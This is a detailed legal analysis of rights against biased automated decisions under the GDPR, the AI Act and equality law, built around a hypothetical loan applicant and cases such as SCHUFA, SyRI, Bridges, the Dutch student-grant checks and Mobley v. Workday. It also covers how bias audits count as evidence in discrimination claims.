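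People who worked on recruitment tools had the most experience with bias, but had to improvise. One provider used nationality to test for ethnic bias because CVs rarely state ethnicity. Another organisation replaced applicants' addresses, which can indicate social class, with their distance from the workplace. Distance reveals less, but it may still distinguish one neighbourhood from another.

To reduce the risks, the people interviewed relied heavily on human oversight, even though experiments with recruiters have found that people often follow biased advice. They also mentioned more representative data, regular bias tests and outside audits. In most cases FRA couldn't tell why an organisation had chosen a particular safeguard or whether anyone had checked that it worked. Several interviewees welcomed the AI Act because it would help them assess risks and would hold their competitors to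 the same rules.

An AI system used in prisons estimates, among other things, how likely inmates are to reoffend or become violent. The organisation that uses it told FRA that two audits had found no bias related to the system's variables. However, an expert said that the system appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk levels. Both statements could be true, because auditors can examine every variable without comparing Roma prisoners' scores with those of other prisoners.

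## Legal rights against automated decisions

Under the AI Act, providers and public authorities are responsible for examining training data. People turned down by an automated system have their own rights, mainly under the GDPR. They may be able to get an explanation and have a person review the decision, but they are unlikely to learn much about the training data.

Suppose Ana, who recently moved to the country, applies online for a loan of 10,000 euros. The bank buys a credit score from an agency, and its website automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60 out of 100. Ana scores 54. The agency trained its model on the repayment records of 50,000 people born in the country and only 80 recent immigrants, so its scores are unreliable for people like Ana, but neither she nor the bank knows this.

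### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to" certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so a company can break the law even if the person affected never objects. The ban applies when three conditions are met.

Article 22 applies only to decisions, a term the Court interprets broadly, and only if they are "based solely on automated processing". Such processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict things like someone's reliability or performance at work. A bank can't avoid the ban by having a clerk approve every result unread. According to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role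 when the company dismissed drivers its software suspected of fraud. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber was also fined 825 million euros over automated decisions of the kind Article 22 restricts.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover decisions where a human reviewer really considers each case. Those decisions may still be biased, since people in experiments often followed discriminatory advice.

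Finally, the decision must have a legal effect or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Losing a benefit is a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human involvement.

The ban has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if an EU or national law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Ana's bank would probably rely on the first. Under the guidelines' narrow definition of "necessary", the bank would have to show that no less intrusive method would work as well. A bank that receives thousands of applications a day could show this more easily than one that receives ten.

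A company that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Special-category data, such as ethnicity or health, may not form the basis of an automated decision without explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Article 4a of the AI Act may allow a bank to use ethnicity to test a model for bias, but it doesn't allow the bank to use ethnicity to decide who gets a loan.

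Human review would help Ana if the agency had confused her with someone else. It may not help if the problem is in the training data, because a loan officer who sees only her file and her score cannot know that the model learned from so few immigrants' records.

### When a score counts as the decision

The bank rejected Ana, but the agency calculated her score. If only the rejection counted as a decision, the agency could decline to explain its method because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain a method it didn't know. The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 with its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21).

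A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but said the factors it used and their weights were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

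The Court did not set a percentage. Ana's bank clearly draws strongly on the score, because its website rejects everyone who scores below 60. If loan officers instead reviewed 1,000 applicants with low scores and rejected 970, the score would probably still count as the decision. If they rejected only 600, and could give other reasons for doing so, the agency could plausibly argue that its score was one factor among several. SCHUFA said after the judgment that most of its clients did not treat its score as decisive on its own.

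Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. Advisers at the public employment service made the final decisions about support, but the court held that the estimate could still be an automated decision if it largely determined what they decided. The reasoning might extend to a score that selects benefit claimants for checks, at least where the check itself seriously harms them, as it did in the Dutch childcare scandal when new claimants waited months for their money.

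An agency whose score counts as a decision must qualify for one of the three exceptions. SCHUFA pointed to a German law on credit scoring, but the Court of Justice seriously doubted that this law was compatible with the GDPR and left the question to the German court.

### What explanation a company owes

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people request a copy of their personal data. For decisions covered by Article 22, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22) in February 2025.

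A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave the customer information suggesting that their credit was good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

The Court ruled that an agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be acceptable to show how far different personal data would have changed the result.

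For example, the agency might tell Ana that her income counted in her favour, but that she had lived at her address for only 14 months. With three years there, she would have scored 63 and got the loan. This explanation is useful because time at an address can be a proxy for recent immigration, so Ana might now suspect indirect discrimination. But the agency would not have told her why its model treats a recent move as a risk, or how few immigrants' records the model had learned from.

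Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, companies that raise this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that normally excluded trade secrets from the right of access was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

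The same procedure applies to information about other people. An expert in the Austrian case had suggested disclosing other people's scores calculated by the same rule, so that the customer could check the agency's account. Seeing those scores would help Ana far more than seeing only her own, which can't show whether the model treats immigrants worse than others. An authority or court could examine the other scores even if it decided not to show them to her.

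Later decisions suggest that vague explanations have become riskier. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros because it had automatically rejected credit card applications from people with good credit and then failed to explain the rejections properly. That November, the German court that had referred the SCHUFA case found the credit agency's explanation to the applicant inadequate.

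### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring. The right applies only when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and that person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 differs from Article 22 mainly because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. If a loan officer rejected Ana's application after carefully considering an AI system's advice, Article 22 would not apply, but Article 86 could. The deployer would then have to give her, if she asked, a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Article 86 does not give her a right to a human review or to have the deployer reconsider.

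It is less clear whom she should ask when two companies are involved. If the agency runs the AI system and sends the bank only a number, the bank might argue that it isn't the system's deployer, and the agency could reply that it didn't make the loan decision. This resembles the gap that the SCHUFA judgment closed under the GDPR.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. For consumer loans it may therefore add little to the revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states must apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender assesses a consumer's creditworthiness wholly or partly by automated processing, the directive entitles the consumer to a human review and an explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing.

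People may not be able to rely on Article 86 until December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect.

### What the applicant learns about the training data

Ana could use several of these routes at once.

| Route | Whom she asks | What she can obtain | What she learns about the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of access (GDPR, Article 15) | The agency and the bank | Her own data and an explanation of how they led to the score | At most, what it contains about her |
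| Safeguards (GDPR, Article 22) | Whoever made the automated decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Probably nothing |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The bank | An explanation and a human review | Possibly a general warning about the risks |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably nothing |
| Complaint to an authority | The data protection or market surveillance authority | An investigation, if the authority pursues the complaint | Whatever the authority chooses to disclose |

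If Ana had borrowed money before, her old loan might be among the agency's training examples. She could then ask for her record and have mistakes in it corrected, if the agency could still identify her in the data. Correcting one record out of 50,080 would hardly change the model, and the right of access does not cover other people's records.

A complaint is the most promising way to get the training data examined. Data protection authorities can demand the information they need for an investigation. Once the high-risk rules apply, market surveillance authorities will also be able to inspect the training data of high-risk systems. Either authority could discover that only 80 of the records came from immigrants. But Ana would need to give them a reason to look, and the only factor in the explanation she received is her address.

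### The SyRI judgment

People can sometimes stop a system without proving that it is biased. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers had brought the case.

SyRI could combine 17 categories of government data, including data on people's work, housing, education, debts and benefits. An organisation working for the government replaced names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. If someone matched the model, the system could produce a risk report identifying the person to an agency as worth investigating. The government did not tell people that it had analysed their data, or automatically notify the subjects of risk reports.

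The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. It tested the law against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows a state to interfere with it only when necessary in a democratic society. The interference was serious because the law allowed the state to link so much information, and because a risk report could significantly affect someone's private life. The law therefore needed strong safeguards.

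The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not check how SyRI worked, and the people affected could not defend themselves against a risk report. The court concluded that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life, because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough.

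Discrimination played a smaller part in the reasoning. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem neighbourhoods, and the court saw a risk that the system would make biased connections based on low income or an immigrant background. Without the model and indicators, the court couldn't tell whether the government had dealt with that risk. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated, and it did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22.

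This approach helps claimants because the government's secrecy counted against it. The claimants did not need a data audit, which nobody outside the government could have carried out. But the approach works best against the state, because the European Convention binds governments. Ana couldn't use the same argument directly against her bank. The ruling also left open whether a more transparent system using the same data would have been acceptable.

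### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026. The proposal would reword Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of a right not to be subject to them. It would also let an automated decision count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Ana could then no longer object that the bank had enough staff to assess her application, though she could still ask for a human review.

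The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, at first dropped this change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed the deletion, because the Commission's version might have made automated decisions easier to justify. But in April the Council's presidency restored part of it. According to the presidency's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new compromise kept Article 22 as a right and a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under the accompanying recital, which guides interpretation, a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it. A June draft from the Council of the EU (2026) kept that recital, under which companies should also choose the less intrusive of two equally effective automated methods.

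Other parts of the package could affect Ana's access to her data. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. If Ana wanted her data to prepare a discrimination claim, the bank might try to refuse her request on this ground. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) would instead have required the company to show that the person intended to abuse the right. EDRi wants the law to state that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or exploratory.

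The Commission also proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person. Under this definition, if the agency had passed coded loan records to an outside developer to train the model, Ana might have had no right to ask the developer for her own record. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states rejected the definition. However, the Court of Justice has already accepted that coded data may not be personal data for everyone who receives them.

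The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Negotiations between the two institutions can start only after the Parliament has a position, so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

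### The UK's rules

The UK has gone further than the Commission proposed. It kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. A British bank may now make fully automated decisions using ordinary personal data without showing that this is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on consent. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, but in most cases its legitimate interests can be enough. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use special-category data.

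The safeguards are similar to the EU's. The bank must tell the applicant about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Under UK law, a decision is fully automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that means. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it, so it is less certain that an agency's score would count as a decision. If Ana applied in London, she would have fewer grounds for objecting to the automation itself, and no better chance of learning that the model was trained on data from only 80 people like her.

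## How audit results count in a discrimination case

People turned down by an automated system can also sue for discrimination. Equality law applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, and a successful claim can bring compensation.

Most EU claims about algorithms are likely to concern indirect discrimination. The claimant identifies an apparently neutral rule and shows that it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. If the evidence is strong enough, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant, who must disprove the discrimination or justify the rule.

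Suppose the employer starts using a ranking tool trained on its 10,000 old applications. Using the tool, the employer invites 350 of 700 applicants from group A and 90 of 300 from group B to an interview. A rejected applicant from group B sues.

### Identifying the rule

In the *Kalliri* case, the rule to challenge was obvious. Police recruits in Greece had to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. With a ranking tool, the applicant could challenge the whole tool, its cut-off or a single criterion, such as living in the northern district.

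A data audit can show which variables the model learned from and which are proxies for ethnicity. An output test can show which of these variables affect the ranking, for instance by changing only the district on a set of applications and comparing the scores. An outcome audit measures the variables' combined effect, which may be enough if the applicant challenges the tool as a whole.

Equality law must also cover the situation. The EU directives protect all six characteristics in employment, but only sex and racial or ethnic origin in access to goods and services (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023, *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*). A bank whose model underrates older borrowers would not breach these directives, though it may breach national law.

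Discrimination on a combination of characteristics is also difficult to prove. In *Parris*, the Court of Justice held that a rule could not discriminate on a combination of age and sexual orientation if it did not discriminate on either ground alone. So even if an auditor finds that a tool rejects most women over 50 from group B, a court might still require proof of discrimination by sex, age or ethnic origin alone.

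If the rule uses a protected characteristic, or something inseparable from it (an exact proxy), the claim is one of direct discrimination, which an employer can rarely justify. The Court has held that pregnancy is inseparable from sex, but that country of birth is separable from ethnic origin. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, point out that deleting the protected column is no defence if an exact proxy remains, and that UK law doesn't require an intention to discriminate. Members of both groups live in the northern district, so it is not an exact proxy and the claim would be one of indirect discrimination.

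### Showing a particular disadvantage

EU law has no equivalent of the US four-fifths rule. The Court of Justice uses phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more" and only occasionally relies on a figure. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, collected several examples, all about sex discrimination.

| Case | Figures | Enough to suggest discrimination? |
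|---|---|---|
| *Rinner-Kühn* | 89% of the people affected were women | Yes |
| *Schönheit and Becker* | 87.9% | Yes |
| *Gerster* | 87% | Yes |
| *Elbal Moreno* | 80% | Yes |
| *Nolte* (an adviser's opinion to the Court) | 60% | Probably not |
| *Seymour-Smith* | 68.9% of women and 77.4% of men met the requirement | Apparently not |

The *Seymour-Smith* figures give a ratio of 0.89. The employer's ratio is 0.6, which makes the applicant's case much stronger, but no precedent guarantees success. A smaller gap can also count if it has persisted for years.

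The test in the first five cases was only whether most of the people who lost out were women. That test works badly for minorities. Group B makes up 210 of the 560 rejected applicants, or 38 percent, so most of the people who lost out belong to group A. In *Seymour-Smith* the Court recommended a better method, which compares those who benefit with those who don't. Group B makes up 20 percent of the invited applicants and 38 percent of the rejected ones. Wachter and colleagues call this method the Court's "gold standard", although the Court often hasn't followed it.

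The figures must also cover the same population as the disputed rule. The Court once rejected statistics on part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed law applied to all of Germany. By the same reasoning, an average across all of a vendor's clients may be weak evidence about one employer's decision, so a claimant should look for figures on the job she applied for.

An outcome audit is usually the most direct evidence of a disadvantage. An output test can also help, even before anyone has been rejected, because the directives cover rules that "would put" a group at a disadvantage. A data audit alone is weaker evidence because a shortage of group B records may not affect the rankings at all, as experiments with deliberately damaged datasets have shown.

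Claimants can use evidence other than statistics, including common sense and inferences from the circumstances. A height requirement obviously affects women, but the effects of a model with 64 inputs are harder to see, so Wachter and colleagues expect statistics to become more important.

### Shifting the burden of proof

The leading case on opaque systems is *Danfoss* (109/88), from 1989. The Danish company paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, then added individual supplements for things like flexibility and training. Women in the two disputed grades earned 6.85 percent less than men on average, and employees could not tell how the company had calculated their supplements. The Court of Justice held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women show that they earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its pay practices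 don't discriminate.

The Court also considered supplements for the quality of work. It reasoned that if these systematically disadvantaged women, the employer must have misapplied the criterion, because it was inconceivable that women generally did worse work. A claimant could make the same argument about a "good hire" label based on recruiters' choices, though a court might not accept it in a hiring case.

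The employees in *Danfoss* had average pay figures, but Galina Meister had nothing to compare (*Meister*, C-415/10). A Russian-born engineer, she applied twice for a job at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview. She asked to see the file of the person the company had hired. In 2012 the Court held that she had no right to that information, but that a court could take into account an employer's refusal to disclose anything, along with her suitable qualifications and the lack of an interview, when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

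An employer that refuses to disclose an audit takes a risk, but the refusal may not be enough to win the claimant's case. National courts decide how much weight to give it.

General research can help a claimant who has no audit of the system itself to shift the burden of proof, though more specific evidence can rebut it. In 2022 a student without such an audit complained to the Dutch human rights institute that exam software often failed to detect her dark-skinned face. In an interim ruling, the institute found that her experience, together with studies showing that such software works less well on darker skin, was enough to shift the burden of proof to her university. In its final ruling the following year, the institute found that the university had shown the software did not discriminate against her, but criticised how it had handled her complaint.

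Few rejected applicants can gather such evidence alone. *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025) advises equality bodies to use their powers to handle complaints, open inquiries and go to court.

### Justifying the disadvantage

The employer can still win if the tool serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Finding good employees is a legitimate aim. The tool is appropriate only if it helps achieve that aim, and necessary only if no less discriminatory method would work as well.

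A data audit can matter most at this stage. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that a defendant will find it easier to justify a disparity that reflects a "real difference" between groups than one produced by faulty data. The employer's audit traced the whole gap in "good hire" labels to recruiters' choices of whom to hire, but could not establish whether those choices were fair. Because its justification now has to be proved, that uncertainty counts against the employer.

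The employer might answer that its model is 90 percent accurate. Weerts and colleagues expect that some courts may accept accuracy as a justification. But they warn that accuracy measured against biased labels proves little, and that a model may do worse once in use.

Output tests can show whether the tool is necessary. Suppose a second model, without the district variable, invites 40 percent of group B instead of 30 and finds equally good employees. The employer would then struggle to defend the first model as necessary. A claimant rarely has the data to build such an alternative, so the court may have to rely on the employer or an expert to test one.

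### The argument that fairness can't be automated

Wachter and colleagues conclude that a computer can't decide whether a system complies with EU discrimination law. Judges decide case by case how broadly a rule applies, which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and which evidence counts. If a developer builds a fairness measure and a fixed threshold into the software, the developer makes those decisions instead, and may choose whatever makes the product look best.

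They don't object to automated measurement. They want systems to produce standard statistics that would warn companies of possible discrimination and help courts judge it. Their preferred statistic is conditional demographic disparity, which compares people who share some relevant characteristic R, such as having applied for the same job. There is a disparity if

D_R > A_R,

where D_R is the protected group's share of the rejected people with characteristic R, and A_R is its share of the accepted ones.

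In a well-known subset of graduate admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, women made up 46 percent of rejected applicants but 32 percent of those admitted. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants. After the departments were weighted by number of applicants, women made up 40 percent of those rejected and 42 percent of those admitted.

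The result depends on the choice of R. If the employer compares only applicants with the same amount of domestic work experience, the gap between groups A and B might disappear. But if the recruiters were wrong to ignore foreign experience, that comparison would hide the discrimination. Wachter and colleagues would let the courts choose R.

Weerts and colleagues agree that no single threshold can establish compliance. They are more doubtful about measures with adjustable conditions, because choosing the conditions involves a moral judgement that is easy to overlook. They would rather developers explain why a particular distribution of benefits and burdens is right.

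Sargeant and Magnusson think more of the law can be formalised, at least in the UK. They object that measures based on unequal outcomes ignore real differences between people, which the law sometimes allows decision-makers to consider. Their alternative, "conditional estimation parity", focuses on errors in a model's estimates. A lender might reject more people from group B because more of them would default, or because its model overestimates their risk, and only the second is an estimation error. But measuring that error exactly would require knowing the true risk, which they treat as a theoretical construct. If the labels were biased, the measure would face the same problem as any data audit.

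With either reply, a formula can make the comparison clearer, but a judge still has to decide whether district, experience or interest in a job is an acceptable reason for a gap.

### Facial recognition in South Wales

The UK's *Bridges* case shows what can happen when nobody tests a system. South Wales Police used cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged this, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on several grounds.

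One ground was the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions might contribute to discrimination. An expert for Bridges said he couldn't tell whether the software was biased because he didn't have access to its training data. The vendor said the data included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but kept the details confidential. The court found that commercial secrecy might be understandable, but that it did not relieve the police of their own duty to check.

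The police had analysed the false alerts and seen no sign of bias. But the system deleted the data of people who triggered no alert, so nobody knew how many people of each sex or ethnicity had walked past. If 10,000 people from one group and 1,000 from another passed the camera, ten false alerts in each group would mean that the second group's false alert rate was ten times higher.

In *Bridges*, the court found that the police had never taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased. It did not find that the software was biased, although Napolitano lists the case among European cases of biased algorithms. The police didn't necessarily need the training data to check. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested a later version of the software on volunteers. It found no significant difference between ethnic groups at the setting the police used, but more false matches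 for Black people at less strict settings.

### Fraud checks on Dutch students

Van Bekkum's example of checks on students' addresses is based on a real system run by DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. The system gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents. Staff then chose which students to investigate, sometimes by visiting their homes.

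None of the three criteria mentions ethnicity, and DUO did not record it. After journalists reported in 2023 that nearly all the clients lawyers represented in these cases had a migration background, outside researchers examined the system. Statistics Netherlands supplied totals by students' origin, which showed that DUO had selected students with a non-European background disproportionately often.

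The government acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised in March 2024. That November the Dutch data protection authority ruled the checks discriminatory and illegal because DUO had no adequate justification for its criteria. The government set aside 61 million euros to repay more than 10,000 students.

The outcome figures established the disadvantage, and DUO had no defence because it had no evidence to support its criteria. An audit that only checked for an ethnicity column would have found nothing wrong with DUO's data.

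### Job adverts on Facebook

The Dutch and French decisions of 2025 on Facebook's job adverts relied on an output test by an outside organisation, Global Witness. It placed adverts without targeting either sex, then checked Facebook's figures on who had seen them. In France, women were most of the people who saw the preschool teaching adverts but hardly any of those who saw the mechanic adverts. The number of women on Facebook can't explain this difference, because the adverts had the same potential audience. According to Napolitano, other investigations found similar patterns in Germany, Switzerland and the US.

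The test did not show why the algorithm produced this result, but a claim of indirect discrimination doesn't require proof of the reason. Meta defended the system before the French regulator by comparing it to a sports brand that advertises in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one.

The comparison is partly fair, since an advertiser has a legitimate interest in reaching people who might respond. But anyone can buy the sports magazine, while a woman on Facebook doesn't know which job ads the algorithm hasn't shown her. Past clicks may also reflect the same stereotypes that keep women out of certain jobs. Neither regulator accepted the system as lawful, but they can't issue binding orders, and Meta rejected the French ruling.

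### Disparate impact in the United States

The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact, the counterpart of indirect discrimination, in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. A claimant must normally identify a specific employment practice and show that it causes a disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. US claimants usually rely more heavily on statistics than EU claimants do, but they can also demand far more of the other side's records before trial.

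The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then closed pending complaints based only on disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 and the EEOC's plan to withdraw its hiring guidelines continue this policy.

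An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, so job applicants can still bring their own lawsuits against employers. State laws also remain in force. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

#### Mobley v. Workday

In a closely watched US case, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software, which helps employers screen applicants, made recommendations that disadvantaged people by race, age and disability. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court let the claim continue even though Workday isn't the employer, because employers had plausibly given it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates and it might therefore be their "agent".

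In May 2025 the court allowed people aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for this preliminary step is low. More than 15,000 people have joined. Workday has argued that federal age law gives job applicants no disparate impact claim, a view that two federal appeals courts share, according to HR Dive.

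On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse permission for wider group claims about race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says the three disputed features came from two companies, learned from different data, and work only if an employer switches them on. It adds that the data the claimants obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and that the expert declined to say whether the software caused the rejections.

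Workday also says that claimants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. These reports are weak evidence that the features had no effect, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been turned down. Their accounts can't show whether the features changed the overall rejection rate or widened the gap between age groups. An outcome audit would need data on successful applicants as well as rejected ones, including everyone's age.

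The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated. It will hear both sides on the two motions on 9 March 2027.

### What passing or failing an audit means in court

A passed audit is evidence for the defendant but does not give immunity. It can help rebut a claim that a group is at a disadvantage, or support the employer's justification. Its value depends on whether it tested the same version of the tool, on similar applicants, for the same job.

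Accurate figures can be irrelevant to the rule being challenged. In *Bilka*, a German department store excluded many part-time workers from its pension scheme. The store argued that women received 81.3 percent of its pensions but made up only 72 percent of its staff. The Court of Justice still held that the exclusion could discriminate against women, because most part-timers were women.

Complying with the AI Act does not settle a discrimination claim. The presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard does not extend to equality law, so a provider could satisfy the draft bias standard with a measure that a court considers wrong for the case.

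A failed audit doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because the defendant may still have a justification. How much it helps the claimant depends on what failed. An outcome audit with a ratio of 0.6 could shift the burden of proof, while a data audit that finds too few records from group B may give the claimant only a reason to ask for more tests. If the employer knows about a problem and a workable remedy but keeps using the tool unchanged, it will struggle to argue that the tool is necessary.

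This gives companies a reason not to test for discrimination. *Danfoss* and *Meister* reduce the benefit of secrecy, and *Bridges* makes it risky for UK public bodies not to check. But an applicant first needs enough evidence to make a court suspicious, and if a private employer never measured its selection rates, she may have no evidence except her own rejection.
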